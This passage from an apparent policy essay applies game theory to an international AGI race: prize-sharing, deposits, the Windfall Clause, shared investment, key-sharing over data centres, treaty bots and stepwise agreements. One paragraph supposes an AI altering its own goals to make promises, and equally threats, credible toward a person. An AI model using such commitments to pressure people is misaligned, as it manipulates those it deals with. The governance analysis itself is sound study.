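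The share grows with the harm from ruin. It is 8% when D is 100 and 48% when D is 10,000, and it approaches one half without passing it. At one half, leading and following bring the same income but only the leader pays I, so each state would wait for the other to deploy, even if the AI were safe and extremely valuable. Tan defends a share above S* as a buffer in case the danger is underestimated, since a delay only postpones benefits. Splitting I as well as the gain would avoid the standoff.

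A smaller share still reduces the stake. If a state that deploys without a safety certificate always forfeits its deposit, the deposit must be at least (1 − 2S)πV − I:

| Follower's share | Stake that stops deployments harmful to the two states in total | Stake needed if winning is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 |
| 10% | 140 | 620 |
| 20% | 80 | 440 |
| One third | None | 200 |
| 45% | None | None |

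The last column is probably too optimistic about a state that wants dominance. A third of a decisive strategic advantage is hard to define in a treaty, unlike a third of the income from AI. A winner that paid out a third of its profits and kept all its military power might still value its position at close to 1,000.

Tan also expects sharing to make inspections less dangerous. Monitoring calms a race while nobody is close to finishing, but a state that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe AI. It has less reason to do so if it is sure of a share of the prize.

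### Who would pay, and when

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise now to give away part of any enormous future profits. A company would owe nothing until its profits passed 0.1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. That is a little over $100 billion today. The company would then owe 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of gross world product, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of those above 10%.

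In their example, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion, owes $488 billion. That is just under 10% of its profits, well short of Tan's third. Under the same schedule, a company would owe a third of its profits only if they reached about 19% of world product. The money would also go to humanity broadly, so a rival government might receive little of it.

The clause is cheap to sign early, when success still looks unlikely. If the company in the example owed the same amount every year from 2060 on, the promise would cost it about $65 billion in present value. A company with a 1% chance of such success would expect to pay $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. A company that put its chance at one half would expect to pay $32 billion and would be much less willing to sign. After signing, only contract law would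 make it pay, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause by itself probably can't deal with a company that deliberately defies it.

Rivals could instead buy their shares before anyone wins. Bostrom (2025) suggests in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that companies developing AGI sell stock to investors around the world, including governments that compete with the host country. One country might own up to 20% of a company and would earn a return through dividends and a rising share price. In the table above, a 20% share cuts the first stake from 200 to 80.

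Several things would discourage the host government from seizing the company. Influential people at home would lose money on their stock, some of the data centres would be abroad, and the government could sign treaties against expropriation. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* reports Bostrom's view that such a system would be robust because it uses well-tested property norms. But most of those tests involved governments that still needed foreign capital and trade, and a government with a decisive advantage might need neither.

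Stock also gives a rival a smaller share of the power than of the income. Bostrom would allow some shares to carry as many as 1,000 votes each and others only one, and the host could refuse to export the best AI. For these reasons, Bostrom expects America's rivals to keep their own AI projects, though perhaps smaller or less urgent ones.

In joint development, governments pay from the start and own the result together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* models the project on Intelsat, the consortium that built a worldwide satellite network. The paper argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI and preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

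In Bostrom's account of Intelsat, members voted roughly in proportion to how much they invested in the network and used it. The United States dominated at first but gradually lost influence. The Soviet Union built a competing system, Intersputnik. Unlike a satellite network, a project meant to prevent a race for AGI could not tolerate a competitor, so its members would need to ban separate projects and inspect one another. The host country could still seize the project's computers. Bostrom also doubts that a project with staff from all over the world could keep its models secret.

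Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, builds on Tan's model but doesn't divide the prize. A voluntary broker would help laboratories pool chips, data and research, charge them a fee for each deal, and spend the money on making AI safe. The laboratories would therefore pay long before anyone won the prize. The fee would equal the extra expected damage from speeding up AI. Economists call such a charge Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm others.

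Safer AI reduces the share needed. In Tan's example, raising π from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts S* from one third to one twelfth. But Kapelko's condition shows that the broker still needs some sharing. The rush to deploy ends once the AI is 98.75% safe if the follower gets 10% of the prize, but only when the AI is perfectly safe if the follower gets nothing. Kapelko's proof that the danger passes in a finite time therefore assumes that the follower already has some share.

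The broker would exclude laboratories from future deals if they bypassed it to avoid the fee. Suppose each deal is worth 20 to a laboratory, which pays 5 as its half of the fee. A laboratory that expects many more deals won't risk losing 15 on each of them to save 5 once. But exclusion doesn't hurt a laboratory that expects to win the race before the next deal, and nothing in the scheme makes a winner give anything up. Kapelko acknowledges that national programmes could ignore the broker and that some safety research also makes AI more capable. If too much of the funded work has that effect, arranging more deals makes the race more dangerous.

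### A promise by the future winner

A promise to share the prize does little to make up for weak enforcement, because the promise itself must be enforced against the winner when the winner is hardest to compel. If other states could make the winner give up a third of its gains, they could probably also collect a forfeited deposit from it.

A promise to share the prize that nobody can enforce could reassure the follower without restraining the leader. A leader that expects to break its promise is as tempted by the prize as it was before, so the promise doesn't reduce W. But if the follower sees a 40% chance that the winner will hand over a promised half, the promise is worth a 20% share to it.

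*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why such promises can fail even between states that understand each other's aims and would both rather avoid war. A rising state can't commit itself not to demand more once it is stronger, so its declining rival may attack first because it fears the terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. German leaders had this worry about Russia's growing army in 1914. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise after its army had grown. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but didn't cause the war by itself.

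*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows how large a shift in power has to be before bargaining fails. Suppose states A and B divide an income of 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of it and give the rest to the winner. A has a 40% chance of winning a war now and will have an 80% chance once its new AI is ready.

| | A's yearly income | B's yearly income |
|---|---|---|
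| War now, on average | 32 | 48 |
| A permanent agreement | 40 | 60 |
| Peace after A's AI is ready | At least 64 | At most 36 |

Both states prefer the permanent agreement to war. But once its AI is ready, A could expect 0.8 × 80 = 64 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 40. B would then get at most 36, less than the 48 it can expect by fighting now. Even if A gave B the whole 100 in the first year, B would be worse off in total by the end of the sixth year than if it had fought, so a patient B attacks.

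Powell's condition for war between patient states is that the shift in A's chance of victory, times the fraction of income that survives a war, exceeds the fraction destroyed. Here the shift is 0.4 and the surviving fraction is 0.8, so their product is 0.32, which exceeds the 0.2 destroyed. Any shift above 25 percentage points would also meet the condition, and a decisive strategic advantage would shift the odds by much more than that for most rivals. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and finds a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence. B might also choose sabotage or a secret AI project, either of which would be less destructive than a war.

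### What could hold the winner to it

The leader could transfer something valuable before it wins. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by giving away some sources of its new strength, because this can prevent an attack. Similarly, European states once expected a state that gained territory to let others make compensating gains. In the example, suppose A gives B enough chips or technology that A's chance of victory rises only to 60%. A can then insist on 48, which leaves B with up to 52, so B no longer wants a war.

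A must transfer something B can use without A's permission. Chips on B's own territory would qualify, but company stock would not if its value depends on A's courts. A must also be willing to give up part of its lead while it still has reason to fear B. Spreading the technology would also mean that more states could misuse it or lose control of it.

Countries could also divide control so that no government can run the AI alone. Bostrom suggests giving several countries digital keys that send regular signals to the data centres. Suppose nine countries hold keys and the data centres run as long as at least four signals arrive. No single country could shut them down, but any six could do so if the host tried to seize foreign investors' property. The host would need to keep only four key-holders on its side to ignore the other five, so the choice of countries would matter a great deal. The arrangement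 would also work only if the host couldn't rewire the data centres, copy the AI to other chips or build a second project in secret.

AI itself might make promises easier to keep. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce an agreement on behalf of both parties. It recommends *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) as the best extended discussion of how such arrangements could last. That paper argues that AI systems could preserve a detailed set of goals without error and pursue them for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution for this purpose and gave it the means to defend itself.

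An AI system could also bind itself to a promise. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers an AI that promises a person a reward for cooperating. She has no reason to believe the promise if paying her won't benefit the AI after she has cooperated. She could believe it if the AI visibly changed its goals so that breaking its word would be a serious loss to it. But the same change would make its threats believable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise warns that the ability to make credible commitments is "dual-use".

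This solution requires several things that nobody can yet guarantee. Engineers would have to build an AI that reliably keeps the agreement, and each government would have to check that the other hadn't hidden an exception in it. The AI would also need to control something the winner couldn't do without. Otherwise, the winner could switch it off or build another AI that wasn't bound by the agreement. An institution strong enough to prevent that would be close to the singleton that automated penalties were meant to make unnecessary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns that such agreements could persist even if both sides came to regret them.

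The parties could also divide progress into small steps so that no party gains much from a single breach. In Schelling's example, two people each promise to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does. Each fears that if they give first, the other will cheat. If they take turns making small contributions, each can test the other's good faith at little cost.

The escrow model shows roughly how small the steps would have to be. With C at 1, F at 0.8 and an even chance of success, deterring a breach that wins a prize of 10 takes a stake of 8.80. Deterring a breach that raises the defector's position only from 1 to 1.2 takes no stake. If inspectors can stop the defector after one such step, the value of the later steps gives it no reason to cheat. The agreement would therefore need a pause after each step, long enough for inspectors to find any cheating and for the other side to catch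 up.

Powell discusses a model by Fearon that supports this idea. Two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. If each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly, they never fight. But the stronger state keeps asking for a little more, and the weaker one keeps agreeing because each demand leaves it no worse off than a war would. Small steps can prevent war but still let the stronger state eventually dominate. If A's power will keep growing whatever B does, small steps don't prevent war either, because a patient B will foresee the final 36 and attack at the start.

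Some steps may also be impossible to divide. Powell gives the example of a mountain pass or river whose capture suddenly improves one side's chances in a war. The closest equivalent in AI may be the point when AI systems can take over AI research. If the first state to reach that point could pull far ahead before anyone responded, the parties would have to reach it together, with the shares and the division of control already in place.
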